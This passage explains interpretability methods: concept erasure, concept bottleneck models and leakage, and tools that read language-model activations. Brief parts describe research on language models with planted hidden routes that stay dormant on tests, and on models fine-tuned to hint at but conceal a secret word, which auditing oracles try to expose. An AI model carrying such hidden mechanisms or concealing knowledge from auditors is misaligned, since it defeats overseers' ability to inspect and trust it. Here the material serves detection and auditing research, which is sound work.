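The search produces the wrong contrastive answer while shrinking a set, which starts with all three concepts erased. Restoring either stripes or the horse shape brings the label back, so both stay in the set. Restoring the stable doesn't, so the search drops it and stops at {stripes, horse shape}. If it had tried the stable first, it would have ended with a single concept. Canizales and colleagues prove that the one-pass check correctly defines a contrastive explanation without monotonicity, because the definition also requires every smaller set to fail the check. Their proof doesn't cover a search that tests only some of the smaller sets. Trying all the small sets in order would find {stripes}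 and {horse shape}.

They also measured how often the assumption fails. For ten groups of photographs, they took the 50 most widely shared explanations of each kind, chose five photographs for each, and added up to ten random concepts one by one. Abductive explanations remained sufficient in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the group. The lowest figure came from satellite images of rivers that a classifier had labelled as annual crops. For contrastive explanations, the label remained changed in 72% to 94% of the checks when the extra concepts were erased too. An explanation described as enough to keep the label is therefore usually enough, but for some groups only a little more than half the time.

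*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) avoids the assumption when the last layer is a weighted sum and its inputs lie between 0 and 1. The method holds the concepts in a set at their observed values, gives every other concept the value that most helps a rival class, and accepts the set only if the original label still scores highest. In the stable example, stripes alone would fail, with a worst case of 2 − 3 = −1, while stripes and a horse shape would pass with 4 − 3 = 1. This check is exact and takes little compute, but the "concepts" are the individual numbers in the activation, which have no names. Many networks use activations without an upper limit, for which the guarantee doesn't hold.

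A zoologist with a short list of concepts doesn't need the shortcut, because they can test every combination and find the true explanations relative to that list. Three concepts, such as stripes, horse shape and grass, have eight combinations, and ten concepts have 1,024.

### Hundreds of answers for one photograph

Canizales and colleagues tested five pairings of models and datasets. CLIP, used as a classifier, had a vocabulary of 150 concepts. ResNet-18 had 300 and VGG19 had 200, each with one version trained for RIVAL10 and another for satellite images from EuroSAT. The researchers took the vocabularies from common words in photograph captions, removed near-duplicates and words too similar to the class names, then kept the concepts with the strongest average readings.

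The experiments excluded photographs that kept their label when the whole vocabulary was erased. The results therefore leave out photographs whose labels depend on something outside the vocabulary, as well as cases like the exclusive-or network, where erasing everything restores the label. For CLIP, erasing all 150 concepts changed the label of at least 75% of images with every erasure method.

The researchers grouped photographs by how the classifier labelled them, such as "cars labelled correctly" or "trucks labelled as something else". The table shows the average number of explanations per photograph with orthogonal erasure, first from the faster search and then after trying explanations found for other photographs in the group.

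| Group | Abductive, one photograph at a time | Abductive, after sharing | Contrastive, one photograph at a time | Contrastive, after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, correct (ResNet-18) | 43 | 548 | 8 | 1,602 |
| Trucks, mislabelled (ResNet-18) | 29 | 88 | 7 | 46 |
| Cats, correct (VGG19) | 63 | 714 | 7 | 337 |
| Lakes labelled as pasture (VGG19) | 195 | 10,234 | 52 | 665 |

These counts are incomplete because the faster search stopped after 250 rounds per photograph. A single photograph can have so many explanations partly because concepts overlap. If "taxi", "van" and "wagon" all help the network recognise cars, many combinations of them are enough for the prediction.

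Hundreds of explanations per photograph are too many to read, so Canizales and colleagues count how many photographs in a group share each one. They treat a concept with positive strength and the same concept with negative strength as different. A program then picks the explanation that covers the most photographs, adds the one that covers the most of the remaining photographs, and so on. In each of the four main groups, at least one erasure method covered every photograph with five or fewer explanations. Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more photographs than longer ones.

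To see whether the common explanations generalise, the researchers split each group into two random halves and compared the five most frequent explanations in each. They measured the overlap with intersection over union (IoU), so two lists of five that share four explanations score 4/6, or 0.67. The top explanations mostly stayed the same across the halves. When several groups were mixed together, each explanation covered a much smaller share of the mixture, which suggests that the explanations are specific to a group. However, both halves come from the same collection, so if all its zebras share a background, that background would be as stable an explanation as "stripes".

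The explanations depended heavily on the erasure method. The table shows the most widely shared explanation of each kind for cars that ResNet-18 labelled correctly. A minus sign marks concepts weaker than average.

| Erasure | Abductive | Share of photographs | Contrastive | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | flight (−) | 88% | drive, flight (−), animal (−), wild (−), hunter (−), farm (−) | 19% |
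| SpLiCE | wagon, continental, golf, civic | 17% | civic | 47% |
| LEACE | None found | | wheel, barrier (−) | 89% |

With orthogonal erasure, the classifier resembles an OR network with many alternatives, because one concept is often enough to keep the label "car" and it can take six erasures to lose it. With LEACE, erasing "civic" (presumably the Honda model) was enough to change the label on 88% of the photographs. One likely reason is that orthogonal erasure keeps the scores of "taxi" and every other car-related word fixed, so erasing "civic" removes little, while the mean difference that LEACE removes can contain much of what cars have in common. The answer to "Does it need both?" may therefore depend on the method, and the zoologist should say which one was used.

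Searches using LEACE found almost no abductive explanations, mainly because they took too long. LEACE needs a new calculation for each set of concepts, and the faster search often exceeded the ten-hour limit while it was still finding mostly contrastive explanations. With the other two methods, the same search processed 700 photographs in five to ten minutes. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that abductive explanations also generally need more checks than contrastive ones.

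The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, to sort the vocabulary into concepts relevant and irrelevant to each group. They called an explanation fully plausible if its positive concepts were relevant and its negative ones were not. Fully plausible explanations generally outnumbered fully implausible ones, but a substantial share of explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. The set "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" was among the most widely shared explanations for ships that CLIP labelled correctly. "Fairy" and "coal" were each among the top five explanations for farmland in satellite images.

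Irrelevant concepts in an explanation can reveal a shortcut in the network, such as relying on water to recognize ships, but they can also come from the explanation method. VGG19 had the most implausible explanations and the least accurate map to CLIP. In one check, mapping a VGG19 activation to CLIP's space and back lowered a probe's output for "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44, even though no concept had been erased. When "mosquito" appears in an explanation of why VGG19 mistook a lake for pasture, it is therefore hard to tell whether the concept came from the classifier or the map.

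### Would the network ever produce the erased activation?

An erasure experiment changes one part of an activation and leaves the rest alone. Real photographs rarely differ in this way, so Canizales and colleagues compared erasure with editing the image itself. They used an image generator to remove the concepts in certain contrastive explanations, for example by replacing the sea beneath a ship with white, soil or grass. The classifiers still gave 96% of the edited images their original label.

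The removed concepts were still positively present in the activations, which explains this result. The researchers suggest that the network infers these concepts from context, so a ship on a lawn still activates "sea". It is also possible that the vector for "sea" partly represents ships. In either case, there may be no photograph of a ship whose activation contains an average amount of "sea". Erasing "sea" tests whether the last step of the classifier uses that direction, but not whether the classifier would recognise a ship on dry land.

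Another complication is that the erased concept can return when the activation is mapped back from CLIP. In one test on images with wheels, a probe on the classifier's own activations gave "wheels" a score of 0.92 before erasure and 0.79 after it. Erasing the unrelated concept "ears" lowered the score nearly as much, to 0.84. If the label stays the same after erasure, it could mean that the network doesn't need the concept or that the concept was still there. The zoologist should run a stripes probe on each edited activation to find out.

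An unnatural activation can also trigger parts of a network that real inputs never use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small example with steering. One unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ from a four-number activation and outputs zero if the result is negative. The natural activations of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero for all four. Steering adds the mean of A minus the mean of B, which changes the first B activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit then outputs 0.5. This output alone switches the decision to A, as expected, but it does so through a unit that no natural activation turns on.

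Rejecting edited activations that are far from natural ones may not exclude misleading edits. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in four language models. The routes stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to edits. Among edits that produced the intended answer, distance to the nearest natural activation poorly identified those that had used a planted route, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.62. A better test held later units within the ranges they take on natural inputs and measured how much of the decision disappeared. Its AUROC was at least 0.82 when the planted route pushed single units outside their normal range, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

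In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of optimised edit on a grammar task. These figures don't apply directly to the zoologist's classifier, because they come from language models and from edits that replaced or shifted information instead of erasing it.

In the classifiers that Canizales and colleagues adapted, the edit that erases a concept comes just before the final weighted sum, so there are no later units for it to switch on. If an analyst erases concepts at an earlier layer to find out how the network combines stripes and a horse shape, the edit could switch on later units.

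*Inference Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes erasure from interchange, which replaces part of one input's activation with the corresponding part from another. Interchange is useful because the replacement comes from a real input, although the resulting mixture can still be unnatural. The zoologist can also check each erasure against real photographs. With stripes erased, zebra activations should resemble those of plain horses and get the same label. To check the erasure of the horse shape, the zoologist would need photographs of striped things that are not horse-shaped, such as the deckchairs.

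## Building a network that predicts through concepts

When an erasure experiment on a trained classifier gives an odd result, the cause may be the classifier, the concept vectors or the edited activation. Someone who can train a new network can remove some of this uncertainty by building a concept bottleneck model. Its concept predictor turns the photograph into one score per named concept, and its label predictor uses only those scores to predict the label.

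Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one number per concept, and trained each number to match that concept's labels. One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten signs that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. The other sorted photographs of birds into 200 species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

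### Three ways to train the two parts

In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. In use, it receives the concept predictor's scores instead, including mistakes it never saw in training. Sequential training avoids this mismatch by training the concept predictor first, freezing it, and training the label predictor on its scores. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

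label error + λ × concept error

A small λ favours correct labels, even if the concept scores match their named concepts less closely. The table shows Koh and colleagues' results. The knee error is the typical distance from the radiologists' grade, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Knee grade error | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
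| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (read by probes) |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. On the bird task, it reduced accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points, and the joint model, which could adjust its concepts to help predict the species, had the smallest drop.

### Getting the concepts without labelling every photograph

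Few collections have labels for every concept in every photograph. Later designs therefore use a language model to list concepts and CLIP or an object detector to identify which photographs show them. De Santis and colleagues point out that these lists can contain concepts that don't help predict the label, or that nobody can see in a photograph, such as "spicy" and "loud".

One method starts from what a finished classifier has already learned. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts in the classifier, and GPT-4.1 names and labels them. The method doesn't allow class names as concepts, and it merges candidates whose names mean nearly the same thing. The classifier stays frozen while a new layer learns the named concepts, and a linear label predictor then learns to use only a few of them per decision. With the same number of concepts per decision, this method was more accurate than earlier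 bottlenecks.

A bottleneck added to a frozen network in this way is called post-hoc. The zoologist could build one with access to the classifier's activations, even without permission to change the classifier. But the label predictor is new, so its answers describe the new network and only approximately describe the old one.

### Setting several concepts and reading the new answer

A person asks a bottleneck model a change question by overwriting concept scores and running the label predictor again. Suppose a zebra detector scores three concepts from 0 to 1 and has a linear label predictor:

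zebra score = 2 × stripes + 2 × horse shape + 0.5 × grass − 3

It outputs "zebra" when the score is above 0. The first row shows the concept predictor's scores for one photograph, and the other rows show what happens when the person sets some of those scores to 0.

| Set to absent | Stripes | Horse shape | Grass | Zebra score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Zebra |
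| Stripes | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.1 | Not zebra |
| Horse shape | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.9 | Not zebra |
| Grass | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | Zebra |
| Stripes and horse shape | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −2.7 | Not zebra |

The label for this photograph requires both stripes and a horse shape, but not grass. This doesn't involve a map to CLIP, and nothing can restore the concept after the edit.

The scores in Koh and colleagues' bird models had no fixed range, so the researchers set an absent attribute to the 5th percentile of its scores on the training photographs and a present one to the 95th. They also set related attributes, such as all the wing colours, at the same time.

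They used this mainly to correct mistakes. Replacing two of the ten knee scores with the radiologists' values cut the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when they replaced all ten, because its label predictor had learned from true values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true values, so its scores no longer measured the concepts they were named after.

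The answer to such a question describes how the network predicts, not how a change would affect a real knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Setting "swelling" to absent can lower the predicted grade, although reducing the swelling would not cure the patient.

### What a linear layer cannot express

In the table, removing the stripes lowers the score by 1.8 whether the horse shape is present (from 0.7 to −1.1) or absent (from −0.9 to −2.7). If stripes counted only on a horse shape, removing them when the shape is absent would not change the score. A linear layer can't express that condition, because each concept adds the same amount whatever the others are.

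The threshold makes the labels follow the "both" rule when every concept is clearly present or clearly absent. Stripes and a horse shape together give a zebra score of at least 1, and either one with grass gives −0.5. Borderline concept scores can break the rule. A striped deckchair on a lawn might score 1 for stripes, 1 for grass and, because it has four legs, 0.3 for horse shape. Its zebra score is then 2 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 3 = 0.1, so the detector outputs "zebra".

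A weighted sum of concepts can't express some rules, even when the yes-or-no concepts are perfect. Suppose a zoo wants an alarm when a zebra is among the plain horses or a plain horse is among the zebras. The concepts are stripes, horse shape and zebra paddock, and the alarm sounds when the score is above 0. The scores of the two alarm cases add up to the stripes weight, plus the paddock weight, plus twice the horse-shape weight, plus twice the constant. The scores of the other two cases, a zebra with zebras and a horse with horses, add up to the same total. The first total would have to be above 0 and the second would not, so no weights work.

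Koh and colleagues replaced the small three-layer label predictor in their knee model with a linear one. The linear version was about as accurate before any correction, but correcting its concepts helped less, and they could not explain why. Linear layers are nevertheless the usual choice, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026). It lists neural additive models among the exceptions. These pass each concept through its own curve and add up the results, so the effect of stripes can rise steeply at some threshold, but it still doesn't depend on the horse shape.

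### Adding terms for pairs

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, use a decomposition that has room for the condition. It writes a class score as a constant, plus a function of each concept, plus a function of each pair, and so on, where each term contains only what the smaller terms cannot express. For two independent yes-or-no concepts, each present half the time, the AND and OR networks become

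AND = 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25 + (a − 0.5)(b − 0.5)

OR = 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.25 − (a − 0.5)(b − 0.5)

As in the best-fitting sums, the weights on a and b are the same for both networks, but the pair terms have opposite signs.

Bénard and colleagues didn't use pair terms in their experiments because they limited the number of concepts per class to keep explanations short, which left no room for interactions. The version they tested therefore adds up one curve per concept and can't make stripes count only on a horse shape. They suggest approximating an interaction by adding a concept for it, which for the zoologist would be "striped horse".

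With an average of only five concepts per class, the curves still helped on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, raising accuracy from 41.2% with a linear layer to 60.5%. On the birds, which had only about 30 photographs per species, the linear layer did better, at 44.1% against 40.4%.

The class score is still a sum, so the worst-case check from *OPTIMUS-Prime* also works here, and the concepts in the resulting abductive explanations have names. For one satellite image labelled "highway", four of the seven concepts in use, including "on-ramps and off-ramps" and "markings and lanes for traffic", were enough to guarantee the prediction.

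With a short list of concepts, a person can still set every combination and read the label, however complicated the label predictor is.

### When setting one concept should move others

If the list also contains "mane" and "hooves", setting "horse shape" to absent leaves both at their old high scores. The label predictor then receives a combination that hardly any photographs show. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. The other scores must stay fixed if the question is what the label predictor does with horse shape alone, but they should change if it is what the network would output given that the animal is not a horse.

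Ordinary bottlenecks predict each concept separately, and their internal representations can miss even obvious relations between concepts. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) trained concept embedding models, a variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. They used images of handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour. For 13% of the concepts, the closest representation was not that of the matching digit or colour. On the bird photographs, the relations also changed when they retrained the same model from a different random start.

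Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat the scores as draws from a joint normal distribution and learn how they vary together. When a person sets one concept, every related score moves by

(covariance of the two scores / variance of the score that was set) × size of the change

Suppose the score for "yellow breast" has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3 with the score for "yellow belly". If a person raises the breast score from −2 to 2, the belly score rises by 3/4 × 4 = 3. A belly score of −1 would become 2, raising the probability of a yellow belly from 27% to 88%.

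### Conditional questions about concepts and classes

*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that also covers the classes. The model gives every combination of photograph, concepts and class a number called its energy, which is low when the three fit together. The energy comes from three small networks, which measure how well the photograph fits the class, how well the photograph fits the concepts, and how well the concepts fit the class. The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−energy).

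Suppose a photograph clearly shows a horse shape, and the model gives these invented energies to the remaining possibilities.

| Combination | Energy | e^(−energy) |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, "zebra" | 1 | 0.37 |
| Stripes, "horse" | 3 | 0.05 |
| No stripes, "zebra" | 4 | 0.02 |
| No stripes, "horse" | 1 | 0.37 |

Before anyone sets a concept, the probability of "zebra" is (0.37 + 0.02) / 0.81, or 48%. If a person sets stripes to present, only the first two rows remain, and the probability rises to 88%. If they set stripes to absent, it falls to 5%. The table also gives the probability of a concept given the class. If the class is "zebra", the probability of stripes is 0.37 / 0.39, or 95%.

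Xu and colleagues derive formulas that answer several such questions by averaging over many photographs, such as how likely a Kentucky warbler with a black bill is to have a black crown. In their examples, the answers differed from the frequencies in the data by less than 0.01 on average. These probabilities measure how likely things are to occur together under the model, so a 95% chance of stripes in zebras doesn't establish that the label depends on stripes.

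Modelling the relations made the concept predictions more consistent. On the birds, the energy-based model got all 112 attributes right for 71.3% of photographs, compared with 39.6% for the best competitor, a concept embedding model. Accuracy per attribute was similar (97.3% and 96.5%). But after a person corrected some concepts, the energy-based model identified species less accurately than the ordinary bottleneck and the concept embedding model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the competitors' strict bottlenecks. Their own model also connects the photograph directly to the class, so correcting concepts has less effect on the class it predicts.

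### Scores that carry more than their names

A label predictor can use any information in the concept scores. Suppose a joint model scores stripes at 0.93 for zebras and 0.97 for tigers. A reader would take both scores to mean "striped", but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the animals apart. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of concept leakage in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Concepts-task leakage is extra information about the class, as in this example, and interconcept leakage is extra information about another concept. Setting the stripes score to 1 also overwrites this extra information, which can make the answer to a change question unreliable.

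In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) trained models with a single concept. The jointly trained model predicted the class better than a label predictor that received the concept's true value. Independent and sequential models, whose concept predictors are trained without class labels, did about as well as that label predictor.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on CUB, the bird photograph dataset that most of this research uses. The classifiers saw only people's attribute labels for each photograph, not the image, and the best identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time. With the same labels for training, a jointly trained concept bottleneck model reached 58% and a concept embedding model 68%. Each photograph was labelled by one person, often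 unreliably, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling on accuracy, but the gap still needs an explanation.

Many experiments use a cleaned-up version of the labels, in which Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote. These labels agree with those for individual photographs only 82% of the time, partly because a leg or tail may be out of sight. A model that scores 95% on the cleaned-up labels must be predicting some attributes from the species. It could reach perfect concept accuracy just by identifying the species and looking up its attributes.

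To find where the class information enters, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They then trained a linear probe to identify the species from the concept scores alone.

| View behind each concept score | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72% |
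| Patches of 33 by 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patches of 17 by 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patches of 9 by 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 16% |
| Patches of 33 by 33 pixels | Joint | 70.6% | 55% |

Most of the class information came from outside the patch that showed the attribute. Joint training restored some of that information and made the concepts less accurate. Changing the view also meant changing the type of network, so the figures don't exactly isolate the effect of the view.

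Small patches did not guarantee that a score came from the right place. With species-level labels, the strongest response to a head attribute was near the head 80% of the time, but the strongest response to a body attribute was near the body only 18% of the time. The network often predicted belly colour from the head, which identifies the species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

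In another test, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that an attribute describes. The concept embedding model's concept score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. The predicted species still changed in 19.4% of cases, and a person could not have told why from the concept scores.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

Post-hoc bottlenecks have a related weakness. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random directions. As they added more directions, accuracy approached that of the original network. Common sets of named concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random directions. With enough directions, the label predictor can reconstruct the original activation, whatever concepts the directions are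 named after.

They then tested concepts on images of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. A simple rule assigns each image to one of 36 classes based on these three properties. A learned label predictor can make up for bad concept scores, so they also applied the rule directly to the scores.

| How the concepts were learned | Learned label predictor | Correct rule |
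|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% |
| A quarter of the labels wrong at random | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different images | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancel out in training, but systematic ones, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, teach the network the wrong concept. Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs, so it would probably do better on them than on geometric shapes, but a user would have had no warning from the 100% figure. The rule for a red striped square is itself a question that combines several concepts, and a person who set its three scores by hand would have got the wrong answer almost every time.

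### The case for some leakage

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (June 2026) argued against trying to remove all leakage, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A classifier of animals without the concept "scales" can't reliably recognise reptiles unless the information gets in some other way. In tests on the birds, models that limit leakage lost more accuracy as the list got shorter. If the list is incomplete, a network without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either.

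Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it adds accuracy while the network still responds properly to corrected concepts. To encourage this, training also penalises wrong labels predicted when all concepts are set to their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections less reliable on unfamiliar data and help a network learn shortcuts, but regards shortcuts as a problem for neural networks in general.

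In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) add 20 unnamed numbers beside the concepts. Koh and colleagues had warned that nobody can cleanly change a single concept when a model has such a side channel, because the channel may contain the same concept. Marcou and colleagues therefore model the concepts and the unnamed numbers as one joint normal distribution, so that setting a concept also changes the unnamed numbers. They tested their model on birds, with the concept list cut from 112 attributes to 22, and on other animals, with the list cut from 85 to 9. Their model was more accurate than competing bottlenecks and still improved when they corrected concepts.

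Both papers test a network by setting concepts to their true values. The zoologist's change question sets a concept to a false value, such as "no stripes" for a zebra. The unnamed numbers could still indicate "zebra" and keep the label from changing, and they would change only as much as the correlations in the training photographs imply. Leakage that is harmless for corrections may therefore distort the answer to a hypothetical question.

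### Checks before trusting the answers

A builder should first find out where the network's accuracy comes from. Saralajew and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy of a classifier given only the true concept labels, and of a probe given only the network's concept scores. If the network is much more accurate than the probe, some information is reaching the answer without passing through the concept scores. If the network is much more accurate than the classifier, the scores probably carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. For a post-hoc bottleneck, the builder should also train a version that replaces the concept directions with the same number of random ones. If that version is about as accurate, the accuracy is no evidence that the concepts mean anything.

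Each score then needs its own test, using individually labeled photographs that resemble the ones the network will process. Blurring the stripes should lower the stripes score much more than blurring a random patch does, and it should barely change the horse-shape score.

The builder can check the network against real photographs, as with the erasures. Zebras with "stripes" set to absent should get the same labels as plain horses. The builder then has to change two concepts together and compare the results with photographs that have neither, because a network can pass every single-concept test and still combine the concepts wrongly. If a rule connects the concepts to the classes, as in the test with shapes, the builder can apply that rule directly to the concept scores and see how often it gives the right class.

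Every reported answer should also state the values the person set and whether the other concepts stayed fixed or changed. Scores far outside the range in the training photographs are a poor choice because the label predictor was not trained on them. Raman and colleagues found unstable relations, which is a reason to train the network several times from different random starts and ask each copy the same question.

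## Asking about a network's internal states in ordinary language

Probes, formulas and erasure all require someone to choose the concepts in advance. Researchers have tried a more direct method for language models, in which a person types a question and a second language model answers it after receiving activations from the first. If the zoologist uses a language model to sort written field notes by species, they might ask whether the model, partway through a note, already represents the animal as striped and horse-shaped.

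This method doesn't extend directly to an image classifier such as ResNet-18. The answering model starts as a copy of the model under study, so that model must already be able to process language. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate activation for each token at every layer. This means a question can be about one token or a whole passage.

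### Training a copy of the model to answer

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer questions about the original's activations. For training, they needed activations whose content they already knew, so they put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary message, such as a question about the colour of the sky. They recorded the original's activations at layer 15 and fed them into the copy at its lowest layer, followed by a question ("How will the assistant speak?"). Training raised the probability that the copy gave the right answer ("Like a pirate"). OpenAI's language model o1-preview helped write the 16,732 examples, which cover goals, personas and facts stated in the text.

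A copy that always received the activations for the instruction could simply learn to pick out the word "pirate". Pan and colleagues therefore often supplied only the activations for the message that followed. These still contain information about the instruction, because a language model computes each activation partly from the earlier text.

They then told the original model to play a famous person and gave the copy only the activations for the user's messages. When the person was one of 25 scientists, the copy was 18.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying them than GPT-4, which read the whole conversation. On an easier mixture of characters, scientists and politicians, the copy was 2.7 points more accurate.

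In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, in *Activation Oracles*, trained on a broader set of about a million examples. They kept Pan and colleagues' questions and added seven yes-or-no classification tasks, with questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?". They also trained the answering model, which they call the oracle, to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the position the activations came from. That task needs no labels, so it can use any text.

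The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and the question. At an early layer, the method changes the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where v is the activation under study and ‖v‖ is its length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the method adds a vector of length 10 that points the same way as v. The oracle gets the direction of v but not its length. An analyst who feeds in the difference between two activations should remember this, because a tiny difference enters at the same strength as a large one.

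Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that they or others had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrow set of examples. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines the model's internals. On three of four such auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind.

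Results were weaker when the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and showed them only a person's name. The oracles for three open models correctly answered about 14% of questions about favourite foods, sports and so on, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly answered 35%. The fine-tuned open models themselves answered over 80% correctly when asked directly, but the activations given to the oracles may not have clearly contained that information.

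### Describing an activation without a question

Both methods need examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. They use two copies of the studied model. The verbalizer, V, turns an activation z into a short description, and the reconstructor, R, computes an activation from the description alone. Training makes

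‖z − R(V(z))‖²

as small as possible on average. The idea is that a description from which one can rebuild the activation must contain much of what the activation contains. The researchers report the share of the variation in activations that survives the round trip, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

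This signal doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs the descriptions were garbled, yet the reconstructor kept getting better at rebuilding the activations from them. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation.

| | LatentQA | Activation Oracles | Natural language autoencoders |
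|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Activations and a question | Activations, their layer number and a question | One activation and a fixed prompt |
| Training signal | Probability of a known answer | Probability of a known answer or of nearby text | Distance between the activation and its reconstruction |
| What a person may ask | Anything, but training covered goals, personas and facts in the text | Anything, with broader training | Nothing; the person picks an activation and reads the description |

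Describing a network's internal states without a question can give better evidence than asking one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence than a "yes" from an oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, since the oracle could guess that answer from the question.

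The descriptions also contain many false claims, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations.

### Adding and subtracting activations

A description of one activation says little about combinations. In October 2026, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions are compositional, in the sense that arithmetic on activations produces the matching change in the words. They borrowed a classic test from word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should land near "queen". For an analogy "A is to B as C is to D", they computed

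z(B) + z(C) − z(A)

and checked whether the verbalizer's description of the result contained D. The test used ready-made autoencoders for four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and 573 word pairs from 14 relations, such as capitals, currencies and past tenses. Recombining the pairs within each relation gave 30,176 analogies, and the researchers sampled four descriptions for each.

At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word, depending on the model. At the next position, the share rose to 93% for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. At the third position, almost no description contained the expected word for any model. At the fourth and last position, the share was 87% for Llama-3.3-70B but below a quarter for the three smaller models. The descriptions hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word, but they often mentioned B (27 to 34%) and C (45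 to 78%).

The expected word could also turn up for a less interesting reason. Iraq is an obvious association of Baghdad, so a verbalizer that noticed only Baghdad might drift to Iraq without any arithmetic. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked this in two ways:

- **Descriptions that mention neither B nor C.** If the verbalizer reached the answer by way of those words, these descriptions should contain it less often. They contained it more often, in 91 to 95% of cases.
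- **Analogies in which C alone never evokes D.** The researchers had the verbalizer describe C's activation alone and kept only the analogies for which none of these descriptions contained D. The combined activation still produced D in 77 to 82% of descriptions.

Both results come from the position of the word itself. At the next position, the second check lowered the rate for Gemma-3-12B from 74% to 40%, so some of its successes there did depend on C. The second check also didn't test B alone, which matters for analogies like the royalty one, where "king" could evoke "queen". The evidence for compositional descriptions is still good, but only for this kind of arithmetic on isolated words.

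### Why this is not yet "and", "or" and "not"

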